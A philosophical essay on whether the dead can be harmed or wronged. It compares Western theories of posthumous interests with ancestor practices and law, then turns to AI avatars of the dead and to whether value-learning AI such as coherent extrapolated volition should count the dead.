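Partridge had already accepted that consequence. He agreed with Feinberg that an unfelt slander either harms both the living and the dead or harms neither, and he reluctantly chose neither. He thought this conclusion feels wrong because we never quite believe that the victim will feel no effects, and because, as readers of the story, we know something the victim doesn't and so judge his situation from outside. Partridge thought that the apparent harm fades if the people who hear the slander are so far away that word could hardly get back to the victim.

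The explanation is plausible for slander among distant strangers, but less so for betrayal by people close to the victim. Suppose a man's wife deceives him for thirty years and he dies believing that she loved him. Once dead, he can no longer find out, yet his marriage looks worse for him than a happy one would have been. If it was worse for him, a person can be harmed without any change in herself, and Belshaw's principle fails.

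Cécile Fabre thinks that a secret betrayal harms the deceived husband because it makes his experience of his life untrue, whereas a dead man has no experiences that could be made untrue. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, replies that the false belief is not the main thing wrong with the husband's life. If he learned the truth, he would mind having been fooled, but he would also mind never having had the friendship he thought he had. Even on Fabre's view, Edith may have been harmed, because for the last five years of her life she falsely believed that Bill would keep his word.

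### Pleasure, desire and lists of goods

The comparison of whole lives can be written as a subtraction:

value of an event for a person = value of her life with the event − value of her life without it

Suppose that everything else in Edith's life adds up to 100, in some unit of well-being. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for her in themselves, and the sale gives her neither, so her total is 100 whether Bill sells the diaries or burns them. On this view, nothing that happens after her death will change that total.

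On a desire theory, getting what she wants is good for her and failing to get it is bad. If keeping the diaries private adds 5 to the value of her life and failing to keep them private subtracts 5, her life is worth 105 with the fire and 95 with the sale, so the sale has a value of −10. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a life so exactly, but the two calculations differ only in their theory of well-being.

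Other philosophers think that some things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants or feels them. The good things might include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Such a theory can allow for posthumous harm even to someone who never thought about it. Kant wrote that a person who repeats an evil falsehood about him a hundred years in the future "injures me right now". Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that abuse of a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is, just as sexual abuse degrades a woman in a coma who is unaware of it.

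A list theory can also count too many things as harms. If false beliefs are bad in themselves, then an actor who dies expecting a certain director to win an Oscar next year has a slightly worse life if the director loses. Peter Railton objects more generally that nothing can be good for a person if it could never appeal to her, even when she was thinking clearly. List theories also have more trouble saying when the harm occurs. A desire theorist can say that the sale made Edith worse off for as long as she wanted the diaries burnt. But if she never cared about her privacy, a list theorist who thinks losing it harmed her can point to no obvious time in her life when she was worse off.

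Philosophers disagree about which theory of well-being is right, and some choose theirs partly because of what it implies about the dead. This makes it hard to settle on a theory first and then apply it to the dead. Ben Bramble, for example, argues for hedonism on the ground that it excludes posthumous harm. A reader who is more certain that Bill harmed Edith than that pleasure is the only good can just as reasonably reject hedonism for excluding such harm.

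### Trivial, remote and abandoned desires

Desire theories may allow posthumous harm too easily. John Rawls imagined a man whose chief desire is to count blades of grass. If the man also wants somebody to go on counting after his death, it seems absurd that a successor could harm him by neglecting the job. Pitcher offered a rough definition that covers only important desires and interests, which probably excludes the grass. Walter Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead* (Philosophy Now), calls the definition "false and useless". That is harsh on a definition meant to be rough, but a desire's importance is not enough by itself to make thwarting it a harm.

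Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. This is good for her, but it is hard to believe that it makes Parfit's life go better. He suggested that desire theorists should therefore count only desires about a person's own life. Edith's wish about her diaries would still count, but a general wish for world peace would not. Others count only a person's aims, meaning things she has tried to bring about. Edith's wish would count on this view too, because she asked for a promise.

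Mark Overvold proposed a stricter limit. He counted only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time, which excludes every desire about what happens after one's death. According to Bowen, Heathwood once proposed that a fulfilled desire benefits someone only if she knows it has been fulfilled. This deals with the case of Parfit's stranger, but it also means that a man does not benefit from his wife's faithfulness unless he knows about it. Parfit's restriction gives a better result in both cases.

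The hardest cases are about desires that people no longer have. Richard Brandt imagines his six-year-old son deciding that he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty the son no longer wants to, and nobody thinks it would be bad for him to miss the ride. Edith no longer wants anything in 2018, so perhaps her old desire matters as little as the boy's.

One reply is that many desires are conditional on the person still having them. The boy presumably wants the ride only if he still wants it at fifty, whereas Edith's request made sense only if she would be dead when Bill carried it out. But a determined six-year-old might insist that he wants the ride even if he later changes his mind, and it would still seem silly to say that staying at home at fifty harms him.

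Luper argues that a person cancels a desire by giving it up voluntarily. The boy outgrew roller coasters, but Edith still wanted privacy when she died. Heathwood objects that even if the boy had lost his desire through a blow to the head, we could still ignore it on his fiftieth birthday. This objection may depend on how trivial the desire is. Suppose that a stroke in 2012 had made Edith forget her diaries, and that Bill had sold them while she was still alive. Her old wish would surely count for something, although she had lost it involuntarily. Luper's explanation therefore seems sound for serious desires, and a child's plan for a birthday forty-four years away should count for little however he loses it.

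Parfit also gave a reason to disregard the harm even if we admit that it occurred. A patient wakes up in hospital unsure whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation today. He hopes he had the longer one, because its pain would be over. If we may disregard past harms in this way, Bill could concede that the sale made Edith worse off in 2010 and conclude that this gives him no reason to keep the diaries. But the patient is thinking about his own pain. His daughter, on the other side of the world, might well prefer that he had suffered for one hour rather than ten, whenever it happened. Bill is in a position like hers, since the life he can make better or worse is someone else's. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper examines a related argument about desires we no longer care about. He finds that it equivocates, and that Parfit can ignore such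 desires without having to say that events after death don't matter.

### Wronging someone without harming her

A person can wrong someone without making her worse off. If a friend promises to meet you at a bar and doesn't turn up, you might go home early and work better the next day. As Bowen says of a similar case, you may be better off all things considered, but your friend has still broken a promise to you. According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher started by arguing that we can wrong the dead, because fewer people doubt this, and then argued that we can harm them.

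Dees (2019) describes a case in which the distinction between harming and wronging the dead matters. Antonio has told his family all his life that he wants his body buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire authorises doctors to remove his organs, reasoning that a dead man has no interests and that the organs can save lives. If she is right that he has no interests, she hasn't harmed him, but she may still have wronged him by letting the doctors use his body without his consent. She therefore needs more than that claim to justify her decision.

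Partridge thought that we can wrong the dead but not harm them. If Alfred Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals, he argued, Nobel's life would have been no different. But people make wills because they trust their successors to honor them, and anyone who breaks a will weakens a practice she may want to rely on herself. Partridge concluded that a community of people who care about what happens after their deaths has good reason to require respect for the wishes of the dead.

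This is a good reason to have laws about wills, but it works less well for a wrong that nobody discovers. If Bill had sold the diaries to a private collector who kept the secret, nobody's trust in promises would have suffered, but he would still have broken his word to Edith. Partridge could answer that the rule applies in secret too, since a rule against betraying the dead would be of little use if it allowed betrayals that nobody noticed. Even so, his argument better explains why the living need the rule than why breaking it wrongs Edith in particular.

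The idea of the ante-mortem person also helps explain whom Bill wrongs when he breaks his promise, even though she no longer exists in 2018. He made the promise to her while she was alive, and he owed the fire to that living woman. This addresses the objection that only an existing person can be wronged, which someone may hold if they think that only an existing person can be harmed. The explanation doesn't depend on a theory of well-being, so a hedonist can accept it. It doesn't cover every wrong, because Nobel's family might have promised him nothing, but it shows that someone can defend duties to the dead without first showing that the dead can be harmed.

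### Moral standing and rights

Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, notes that people who go to great trouble over someone's last wishes seem to assume that they are acting in her interests. The opposing argument is that the dead do not exist, so nothing is good or bad for them, so nobody can owe them anything. Luper accepts that the dead do not exist but holds that things can still be good or bad for them, since some events after a person's death advance or hinder her interests. He concludes that the dead have moral standing.

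On Luper's view, a dead person has standing because of the interests she had while she was alive. He does not claim that a corpse has interests, and he rejects backward causation. His conclusion depends on a theory of well-being that allows desires to fail after death. A hedonist who accepts everything he says about time will still find no interest that anyone could hinder after a person's death.

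Bowen asks whether the dead can hold rights, and the answer depends partly on what a right is. According to the will theory, a person holds a right if she has some control over somebody else's duty, such as the power to waive it. It is hard to see how the dead, or babies, could hold rights on this theory. According to the interest theory, a right protects the holder's interests, so the dead can hold rights if they have interests of a suitable kind. Bowen prefers a demanding version of the interest theory for moral rights, on which a person's own interests must help to explain why others have the duty.

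Bowen rejects Matthew Kramer's argument that the dead can hold legal rights because they remain present in other people's lives through memories, influence and the things they leave behind. On that view, Shakespeare can hold rights for far longer than an ordinary philosopher, and a notorious tyrant for longer than a harmless neighbour. A woman who died without family or friends might have no rights at all, though nobody could need them more. Kramer's test resembles Mbiti's rule that the living-dead keep their place only while someone remembers them. Bowen is right that a person's standing should not depend on how well known she was.

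Bowen argues that the dead have interests for much the same reason as the living. We want our work to succeed and our friendships to be real, and whether we get these things depends on the world rather than on our experience of it. Much of what determines whether we get them is still unsettled when we die. Bowen says that anyone who denies that the dead can hold rights should be able to explain why death is bad for the person who dies, and how things can be bad for someone without affecting her experience.

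Hedonists and Belshaw can meet the first test but have no easy answer to the second, because they deny that such things are bad for anyone. Bowen admits that his opponents can reject a test, though with consequences that many people would find unacceptable. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the dead can hold rights, not which rights they hold or how strong those rights are against the needs of living people, such as the patients waiting for Antonio's organs.

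### Whether the claim weakens with time

Geoffrey Scarre argues in *Speaking of the Dead* that it is as wrong to slander a woman who died in 1750 as one who died last month, though people often feel that the recent case is worse. He reasons that if the victim of slander is the ante-mortem person, the woman as she was when alive, then the moral consideration we owe her does not decline as the years pass.

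The conclusion follows from the ante-mortem view. If Bill had kept the diaries and his great-grandson had sold them in 2118, the sale would have frustrated the same desire Edith had in 2010 and affected her life just as much as the 2018 sale did. On Kramer's view, her claim would have faded with her presence in other people's lives, but Bowen found this part of his view the hardest to accept.

Scarre can explain why wronging the recently dead seems worse than wronging the long dead, while still holding that the dead person is wronged equally in both cases. Someone who slanders a woman a month after her death also hurts her widower and children, and strangers are more likely to believe the lie while people still talk about her. Someone who slanders her 250 years later wrongs fewer people but wrongs her just as much. Over time it also becomes harder to know what the dead wanted. Bill heard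 his grandmother's request, but his great-grandson might have found only a box of diaries with no instructions. The great-grandson would then have had a good excuse for selling them, though her claim would have been just as strong.

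## How the claims of ancestors differ from posthumous interests

Suppose a widow called Maria asks her son Daniel to cremate her, and he promises to. Two days after her death, his uncle comes back from a diviner, who reports that Maria has changed her mind and now wants her body to lie whole in the family tomb. Daniel can't satisfy both requests by putting her ashes there.

The usual Western view of posthumous interests is that Maria no longer exists and cannot say anything new, but on the other views in the table, she may well have sent the message. The table gives the most common view in each case and leaves out dissenters such as Xunzi, who thought that the dead have no awareness.

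| | Does she exist now? | What can she want? | Can her wants change? | Who speaks for her? | When does her membership end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbiti's living-dead | Yes | Food, drink, obedience, news of the family | Yes | Elders and others who dream of her | When the last person who knew her dies |
| Chinese ancestor rites | Yes, for most villagers; scholars disagree | Offerings, an heir, a place at an altar | Yes | Mediums, divination blocks, dreams | At the family altar, after four generations by Zhu Xi's rule |
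| Merina reburial | Yes, though some also call her dust | New cloth, company, respect for the tomb's rules | Yes | People who dream of her | When nobody opens the tomb; her name goes much sooner |
| Toraja funerals | Yes, near her body and later in Puya | Meals, company, a funeral that suits her rank | Yes | Relatives who dream of her | Her place in the house ends with the funeral; her place in the tomb can last for generations |
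| Posthumous interests | Usually no | Only what she wanted in life | No | Her will, her executor, people she told | At death, but her interest has no end date |

### A wish she had and a wish she has

People on both sides could agree that Daniel should follow Maria's latest wish. If she still exists and has changed her mind, he should do what she wants now, just as he would if she had changed it in hospital the day before she died. If she no longer exists, he can go only by the wish she expressed while alive. Much of the disagreement about the diviner is therefore over whether Maria exists and can get a message through, rather than over what a son owes his mother.

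On Mbiti's account, Maria is one of the living-dead and can give her family instructions. If the elders accept the message, Daniel should bury her. He wouldn't be breaking his promise, because she has released him from it.

People in the Taiwanese village of Ch'i-nan would probably reason the same way, since they accepted that a dead father could disinherit a son through a medium. Xunzi would deny there was any later wish to follow. He might still favour a burial, because he thought mourners need the proper rites, and the rites he describes end at a grave.

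Merina relatives would have wanted a tomb burial for the woman even before anyone consulted a diviner. Once Daniel has burnt her body, they can't rewrap her remains, and she would miss every later famadihana. They might also fear that their children would fall ill if they refused her.

A Toraja ancestor blesses the family only if her bones lie in the family's own tomb, so Maria's relatives would also have a stake in where she is buried. But they wouldn't need to decide this week. Her body would stay at home, perhaps for years, and she would be treated as a sick person. She might appear in somebody's dream in the meantime.

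A Western desire theorist would tell Daniel to cremate her, because burial would frustrate the wish she had in life and so, on Pitcher's account, harm her. A hedonist would deny that burial could harm her but could still say that Daniel should keep his promise.

The Western answer also depends on what Maria thought about diviners. Suppose she told Daniel, "Burn me, unless I send word that I've changed my mind." If the dead don't exist, she can't send word, whatever the diviner says, so Daniel should still cremate her. But if she said, "Burn me, unless your uncle's diviner tells you otherwise," the diviner's message counts even if he invented it, because she wanted her family to go by what he said.

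A wish fixed at death can still call for different actions as the living learn more. Suppose Maria preferred the tomb but asked for cremation because she thought the tomb was full, and Daniel then finds an empty shelf. He can bury her there to respect what she wanted in life, without supposing she has wanted anything since.

Daniel may be unsure whether the dead exist. If he thinks the diviner has a one in ten chance of being right, he should give more weight to Maria's earlier wish. However, he has some reason to wait, because he can bury her now and cremate her later but can't do the reverse. He risks waiting so long that he breaks his promise without ever deciding to.

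### Gifts, debts and strangers

Daniel's uncle may argue for the tomb by saying that an ancestor who has food, cloth and company can protect her relatives, while one who lacks them can make their children ill. Many duties to ancestors are part of such an exchange, which often began while the ancestor was alive. If Maria had lived in Ch'i-nan and left her field to a niece, the niece would have had to feed her after her death.

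On the Western view, Maria can do nothing more for Daniel, but he still owes her the cremation he promised. This contrast doesn't make duties to ancestors selfish. Alfrida Lantong's son spoke of what his mother had already done for the family, and such gratitude doesn't depend on further blessings. A Western heir may benefit too, for instance by receiving a house along with his instructions.

The views also differ over who has to act. Suppose Maria dies in a foreign city and has no living relatives. To a Taiwanese villager, she would be a stranger's ghost, whom people feed now and then but nobody has to look after. In *Duties to the Dead*, the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska gives a reason why people who never met her might owe her more.

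Stemplowska argues that justice partly concerns whether people have a fair chance of getting what they care about, including things that can happen only after their deaths. Chopin, for example, wanted his heart buried in Warsaw. If a thief takes a novelist's manuscript from her publisher, whoever returns it removes an obstacle to her success, whether or not she is still alive. Stemplowska assumes that bystanders can have duties to remedy injustices they didn't commit. So if a funeral company took Maria's money for a cremation it never meant to provide, a city official who discovers the fraud may owe her the cremation. The argument doesn't require that the official can benefit or harm Maria now that she is dead.

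Stemplowska rejects such claims when the preference is too irrational, results from injustice, or would burden other people too much. She would like her adult daughters to speak to her every week, but she doesn't think they have a duty to, because it would restrict their autonomy too much. Maria's cremation would probably not be too great a burden, since it takes an afternoon, but much of what ancestors ask for would be. A Merina ancestor can expect decades of attention and may forbid her descendants to grow garlic in a certain place. Relatives may accept such demands from one of their own, but a stranger could hardly have a duty to meet them.

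The historian Antoon De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, combines the two kinds of duty. He thinks everyone alive has to respect the dead, but only particular people and institutions, starting with family and friends, have to protect them. On his view, a stranger mustn't mutilate Maria's body, but Daniel is responsible for making sure she gets her funeral.

### Dreams, diviners and divination blocks

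The diviner's report suits Daniel's uncle, who would run the funeral as the senior man and has always wanted the family's dead in one place. Messages from the dead often support the authority of the people who receive them, as they can among the Kamba. A younger relative who doubts a message may seem to doubt the elder as well.

Some messages from ancestors are inconvenient for the person who receives them. The Toraja nobleman whose mother complained in his dreams had to kill a buffalo for her. The expense is a reason to think he was sincere, but he could still have mistaken his own guilt for his mother's voice.

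Chinese families have a method that depends less on the messenger. They ask a god or an ancestor a question, then drop two crescent-shaped blocks, each flat on one side and rounded on the other. If the blocks land with different sides up, the answer is yes. Two rounded sides up usually mean no, and two flat sides up often mean that the spirit is laughing or that the question was unclear. For an important matter, a family may want three yeses in a row.

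If each block is equally likely to land either way up, a throw gives a yes by chance half the time, and three throws in a row all give a yes one time in eight. Requiring three in a row therefore makes a family less likely to act on a false yes. If a family instead accepts a single yes and keeps throwing until it gets one, it will succeed within three throws seven times in eight.

The choice of question can also decide the result, even though neither man can easily control how the blocks fall. Suppose three yeses are required. If Daniel's uncle asks, "Do you still want us to cremate you?", the blocks will by chance fail to give three yeses seven times in eight, and the cremation will be rejected. If Daniel asks, "Do you want to lie in the tomb?", the tomb will be rejected just as often, so whoever chooses the question has a good chance of getting his way.

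Daniel could test the diviner by asking what Maria used to call him as a child. He could also send his sister to a second diviner without telling her what the first one said. If the second diviner also reports that Maria wants the tomb, their agreement is some evidence, but in a community where almost everyone wants to lie in the family tomb, two diviners who were only guessing would probably agree too.

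Families may also judge a message by what happens afterwards, but hardly any outcome would convince a believer that the diviner had made a mistake. After the fire in the Merina story, Andrianambololona's descendants concluded that he was angry, but they could have concluded that he was patient if nothing had burned. If Daniel buries Maria and his daughter falls ill anyway, his uncle can blame another ancestor.

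### Wills and executors

Whether a report about what Maria wanted while she was alive is true depends on facts about the past, and she may have left evidence of them. If she wrote a will, her relatives can examine the signature and question the witnesses. If she talked about her funeral, several people may remember what she said.

But Daniel may be the only person who heard his mother's request, and a cremation might save him the price of a funeral feast. His story is almost as hard for his uncle to check as the diviner's is for Daniel. People can record a fixed wish while the person is alive to correct them. If nobody recorded his mother's, her relatives may have only one man's word for it, as they do after a dream.

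Even a written wish needs somebody to interpret it. De Baets notes that people often misread the wishes of the dead, intentionally or not. He would give a lot of weight to a clear and reasonable wish about a funeral, but would not treat it as decisive in every case.

English law has traditionally given Maria's wish less force than that. In *Williams v Williams* (1882), the judge held that a man's instruction to burn his body did not bind his executors, the people who carry out a will. Nobody owns a corpse, so a person cannot leave their body to someone in a will. If Maria had named Daniel's uncle as her executor, he could lawfully have buried her, even if his only reason was the diviner's report. Under German law, by contrast, relatives generally have to follow a dead person's known wishes about her body.

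The dead have more control over property, but English law restricts how long a person can tie it up for future generations, and a court can give part of an estate to dependants for whom the will provided too little. One reason for these limits is that circumstances change and the dead can't revise their instructions.

A time limit on an ancestor's claims is less necessary if she can change her mind. Merina elders, for example, could lift the taboo on pork with a blessing, whereas a trustee who finds that a dead benefactor's conditions no longer make sense has to go to court. The ancestral arrangement is more flexible, but the same living people who ask for a change also announce that it has been granted.

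### What the courts protect

If a newspaper falsely calls Maria a thief after her death, common-law courts will generally not let Daniel sue on her behalf. He can sue only if the story also defames him. De Baets quotes the old maxim that a personal action dies with the person. He accepts the saying that you cannot defame the dead only in the sense that the dead no longer feel the defamation.

German courts give the dead more protection. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a ban on *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's novel about an actor who resembled Gustaf Gründgens. Gründgens had died in 1963, and his adopted son brought the case. The judges held that people keep a claim to respect after death, but their need for protection shrinks as the memory of them fades. The Constitutional Court let the ban stand in 1971. The German rule is close to Mbiti's, although the judges set no endpoint as definite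 as the death of the last person who knew the deceased.

Some international lawyers would go further. De Baets quotes a judge at the International Criminal Court who found it "self-evident" that victims remain victims after they die, and who allowed their successors to exercise their rights. De Baets rejects this opinion and thinks few people share it. He says that the dead have no rights and cannot be harmed, but that the living have duties because they attribute dignity to the dead. He thinks these duties mainly benefit society, and he admits that "duties regarding the dead" would be a more exact name for them. If De Baets is right, Daniel has a duty concerning Maria, but he owes it to the living.

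In China, Article 994 of the Civil Code protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. If someone harms any of these, her spouse, children or parents can sue. If she has no spouse or children and her parents are dead, other close relatives can sue. The Code's list of close relatives stops at grandchildren, so her descendants' right to sue ends two generations before Zhu Xi's rule would remove her tablet from the altar.

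The article protects Maria only through her family. If a stranger damages her grave, Daniel can sue. If Daniel and all his relatives agree to bury her against her wishes, no one else can sue them.

### AI imitations of the dead

Companies now sell AI imitations that seem to let the dead speak for themselves, copying a person's face, voice and manner from photographs and recordings. Cheng (2025), in *The law of digital afterlife*, considers China the most advanced in both the technology and its sale.

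City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes one such imitation, an avatar of a man named Dongzi who had died in a car accident a year earlier. Nobody had told his elderly mother, who took the avatar on her tablet screen for her son and asked it to remember to call her. It nodded and said, "Okay." The founder of Super Brain, the company that made the avatar, called it a "well-intentioned lie" and said the company always gets the consent of the dead person's family, according to The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks from AI ‘digital humans’*.

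Suppose Daniel's uncle orders an avatar of Maria and asks it where she wants to lie. If it answers "in the tomb", he has not learned of a wish she formed after death, because a program that imitates Maria's voice is not Maria. The answer might be weak evidence of what she wanted in life if the recordings include something Daniel never heard, but the recordings themselves would be better evidence. According to Soha's *"Hồi sinh" người chết bằng AI* (2026), Sun Kai, an executive at another Chinese company, Silicon Intelligence, cut his mother's avatar off from the internet so that she would stay the mother he remembered and not become one who kept up with the news.

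On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, including those over these imitations. As Hunton's *China’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes* (2026) explains, the court told judges how to apply existing law, since China has no dedicated AI law. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that relatives can claim under the Civil Code if someone makes or uses a dead person's digital likeness without authorisation and damages her name, image or reputation.

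For the living, Newsgd mentions no such condition about damage, and describes making a recognisable avatar of someone without her consent as an infringement in itself. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because UDN's *AI換臉、復活逝者都可能侵權 陸最高法首發AI裁判規則* paraphrases the rule in Chinese as requiring that the avatar infringe on the dead person's name, likeness or reputation. A court might decide that unauthorised use of her likeness already does so.

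The guidance gives Maria little protection from her own family. She might have told everyone that she never wanted a digital copy, but if they all want one, no close relative is left to object. In *The Mediatization Attribute of ‘Griefbots’ and Its Relational Regulation*, the legal scholar Chen Xiyi (2025) proposes basing regulation on "maintaining bonds" rather than on the dead person's continuing interests or the mourners' emotional needs. Chen would distinguish private, collective and public mourning, and replace a system based on a person's advance consent with negotiation among several parties. Negotiation might settle a dispute between Daniel and his uncle, but it is less clear how it would protect Maria if they both wanted something she had refused.

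In April 2026, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid using personal information to clone people without their consent. The rules were still a draft on 5 August, when the law professor Chen Bing (2026) called for their early adoption in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*.

Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July. Among other things, they prohibit making users emotionally dependent and damaging users' real relationships (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). They also ban virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, 2026, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*). These provisions protect the people who talk to an avatar rather than the person it imitates.

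Soha reports that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen stopped letting users build their own characters on the day the rules took effect. Doubao's users had made more than eight million characters, many of them imitating dead relatives, and some users felt they were saying goodbye a second time. If Daniel's uncle had made his Maria character on Doubao, he would have lost it because of a business decision, but the real Maria's wish to be cremated would have been unaffected.

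### Western ties to the dead

The contrast between ancestors and posthumous interests arises partly from comparing some people's practices with other people's arguments. Western families also visit graves, talk to the dead and name children after them, and Catholics pray for dead relatives. In France, the president can authorise a marriage to a fiancé who has died. This resembles the Taiwanese weddings for daughters who died unmarried, but the president may allow it only if the facts show beyond doubt that the fiancé consented while still alive.

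Some Western philosophers also base duties to the dead on particular relationships. The Israeli philosopher Yotam Benziman imagines a man who plays a song his beloved despised at her funeral. Benziman thinks the man doesn't wrong her, because the dead have no interests. But he thinks the man, who cared about her interests while she was alive, is obliged to represent her now that she can't speak for herself. On this view, Daniel should argue for the cremation because he is Maria's representative, even though she no longer has any interest in the outcome.

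Franchitti retains the idea of posthumous interests and uses the relationship between the dead and the living to explain why those interests bind survivors. People who love each other commit themselves to each other's interests, and each expects the other to keep that commitment after one of them dies. She concedes that this may not be an obligation in the traditional sense, because the person who could have held the survivor to it no longer exists. But she thinks the commitment is still binding, and that the survivor should continue to be guided by what the dead person liked. For example, someone whose friend loved purple would try to bring purple flowers to her grave.

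Both accounts are closer to ancestor practices than Stemplowska's, because they give duties to particular people and involve continuing attention. They may also share Mbiti's time limit. Suppose Daniel gives in and buries Maria in the tomb. Sixty years later, after everyone who knew her has died, his granddaughter finds a letter in which Maria asks to be cremated. The granddaughter never had a relationship with Maria, so neither account gives her an obvious reason to act on the letter. But if the interest belonged to Maria when she was alive, the granddaughter can still do what Maria asked.

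## Whether a value learner should count the dead

Maria's granddaughter has only one letter to consider, but an artificial agent that planned roads or managed estates would need a general policy on dead people's wishes. If its designers made it a value learner, which works out what to pursue from evidence about what people value, they would have to decide whose values it should serve.

Current AI systems learn mostly from the living. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on aligning AI with a diversity of values, describes the dominant method as shaping a model's behavior with crowd-sourced preferences. A language model also learns from books by long-dead authors, but it can learn from Confucius, as a historian can, without giving any weight to what he wanted.

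### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks what people should do with a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, if they knew how to give it any goal. His answer, usually shortened to CEV, starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they would want if they were better informed. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B.

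Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave other matters alone. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

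The machine starts from a set of people called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky chose the billions of human beings "as they exist today". Those people could later extend the base, for example to chimpanzees, if their extrapolated wishes favoured it.

The dead would be harder to extrapolate than the living. When an early reader asked whether Yudkowsky meant to collect the volitions of current and historical humans and look for trends, Yudkowsky replied that he meant a detailed model of each individual mind. A machine might one day read a living brain, but for Edith, the grandmother with the diaries, it would have only what she wrote and what Bill remembers. But Yudkowsky also guessed that very rough models based on little information might be enough to predict some of what people would agree on. If so, the lack of a brain to read is not a decisive reason to leave Edith out.

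### The case for starting with the living

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online explanation that includes a note by Yudkowsky, gives the reasons for his choice. It first explains why other mammals would not get a vote. One reason is that if people ought to care about mammals, people's extrapolated wishes will include that care, and the machine will protect mammals anyway. Another is that mammals' extrapolated wishes might be bizarre. The article concedes that these two reasons would also allow the builders to leave out everyone except themselves. It therefore puts most weight on a third reason, that mammals are not sponsoring the project, permitting it or getting angry about who controls it.

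The dead are a harder case because some of them did contribute, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, and their wishes are less likely to be alien than those of any other group Arbital considers. Arbital again relies on the third reply. "The people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. Arbital calls it a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without bargaining because it stands out. If the designers at first leave out a dead person such as the physicist Leo Szilard, he cannot object, and if it would be fair to include him, a supermajority of the living can decide to do so once their wishes are extrapolated.

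Starting with the living is sensible advice for rivals who might otherwise fight over the machine. Both sides can count the living, and neither can gain votes by claiming to speak for its ancestors. This choice is also easier to reverse. Yudkowsky wanted a starting procedure that people could later replace, and if the dead had votes from the start and outnumbered the living, the living might never be able to take those votes away.

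An unsigned comment on the Arbital page questions whether the living are an obvious choice. It lists several alternatives, including equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and says that none stands out enough to settle the question. A Merina sponsor who climbs onto a tomb to call his dead by name might well think that counting only the living leaves out much of his family.

The living would also have a conflict of interest when voting on whether to count the dead, since any vote they gave the dead would dilute their own. The outcome is uncertain, too. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, are inclined to deny that events after someone's death can benefit or harm her. Better information might change their minds or make them surer.

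### Cryonics patients and the Toraja sick

The political argument alone would leave out young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and "retrievable" cryonics patients (frozen people who could still be revived), because none of them can vote or cause trouble now. However, Arbital gives four reasons to include them in the base: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, these people will be present in the future, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

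We can test these reasons on the case of Alfrida Lantong, whose family still treated her as *to makula'*, a sick person, in 2019. Her relatives would very probably take offence if told she no longer counted, and so would many families in Madagascar and Taiwan, whose dead have been in their tombs for decades. Avoiding offence is therefore a reason to include far more of the dead than Arbital would include. Defenders of this reason could reply that Alfrida's relatives are already in the base and can use their own votes on her behalf. But a cryonics patient's relatives can do the same, so the reply makes the reason redundant in both cases.

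Whether the person will be present in the future is a better way to distinguish the two cases. A revived patient would have to live in whatever world the machine had shaped. Alfrida's family did not expect her to revive. If she goes on to Puya, the Toraja land of the dead, she will exist in the future too, but it isn't clear that a superintelligence could change conditions there.

A cryonics patient is legally dead, so a base that includes her already extends beyond the living to people who may live again. Alfrida would still be excluded. The designers could instead let each community decide who counts as dead. Toraja nobles would then keep their votes for years after their hearts stopped, while under the old custom a slave would have lost his after a single night. This would make a person's standing depend on the number of buffaloes required for her funeral, which few designers would want.

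The remaining reason is the feeling that it is worse to ignore the living than the dead. Many people share it, but someone who says good morning to her mother's coffin every day may not. So only presence in the future clearly distinguishes the cryonics patient from Alfrida. That is a good reason to include the patient, but Alfrida's absence from the future is a reason to exclude her only if nothing can matter for a person's sake after she is gone, which defenders of posthumous interests deny.

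### Why the designers have to choose

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't escape such choices by telling an AI to follow society's values, because society has no single set of values. They have to decide who has standing, how to measure each individual's views and how to combine the results. They can't "let the AI figure it out" either, because the AI would need an initial group to learn from. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which depended at first on the votes of men.

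By standing, Baum means having one's ethical views included in the process. This differs from moral standing, because an AI could protect Maria's grave for her sake without including her ethical views, as most parents protect a baby who is too young to have any. Someone who wants the dead to count may want them to have either kind of standing or both.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree that combining people's judgements only moves the moral choices to another part of the design. (Kevin Baum is not Seth Baum.) Some 2026 work would rely less on people's preferences. *Position* argues that AI should not follow aggregated preferences, and proposes a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do but "not its final standard",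 and argues for protecting persons from majorities. The dead are still a problem for both approaches. A lawful AI would give Maria only as much protection as the law does, and an AI that protects persons would have to determine whether she is one. Seth Baum had already observed that an AI with a fixed moral theory has the same difficulty with future generations.

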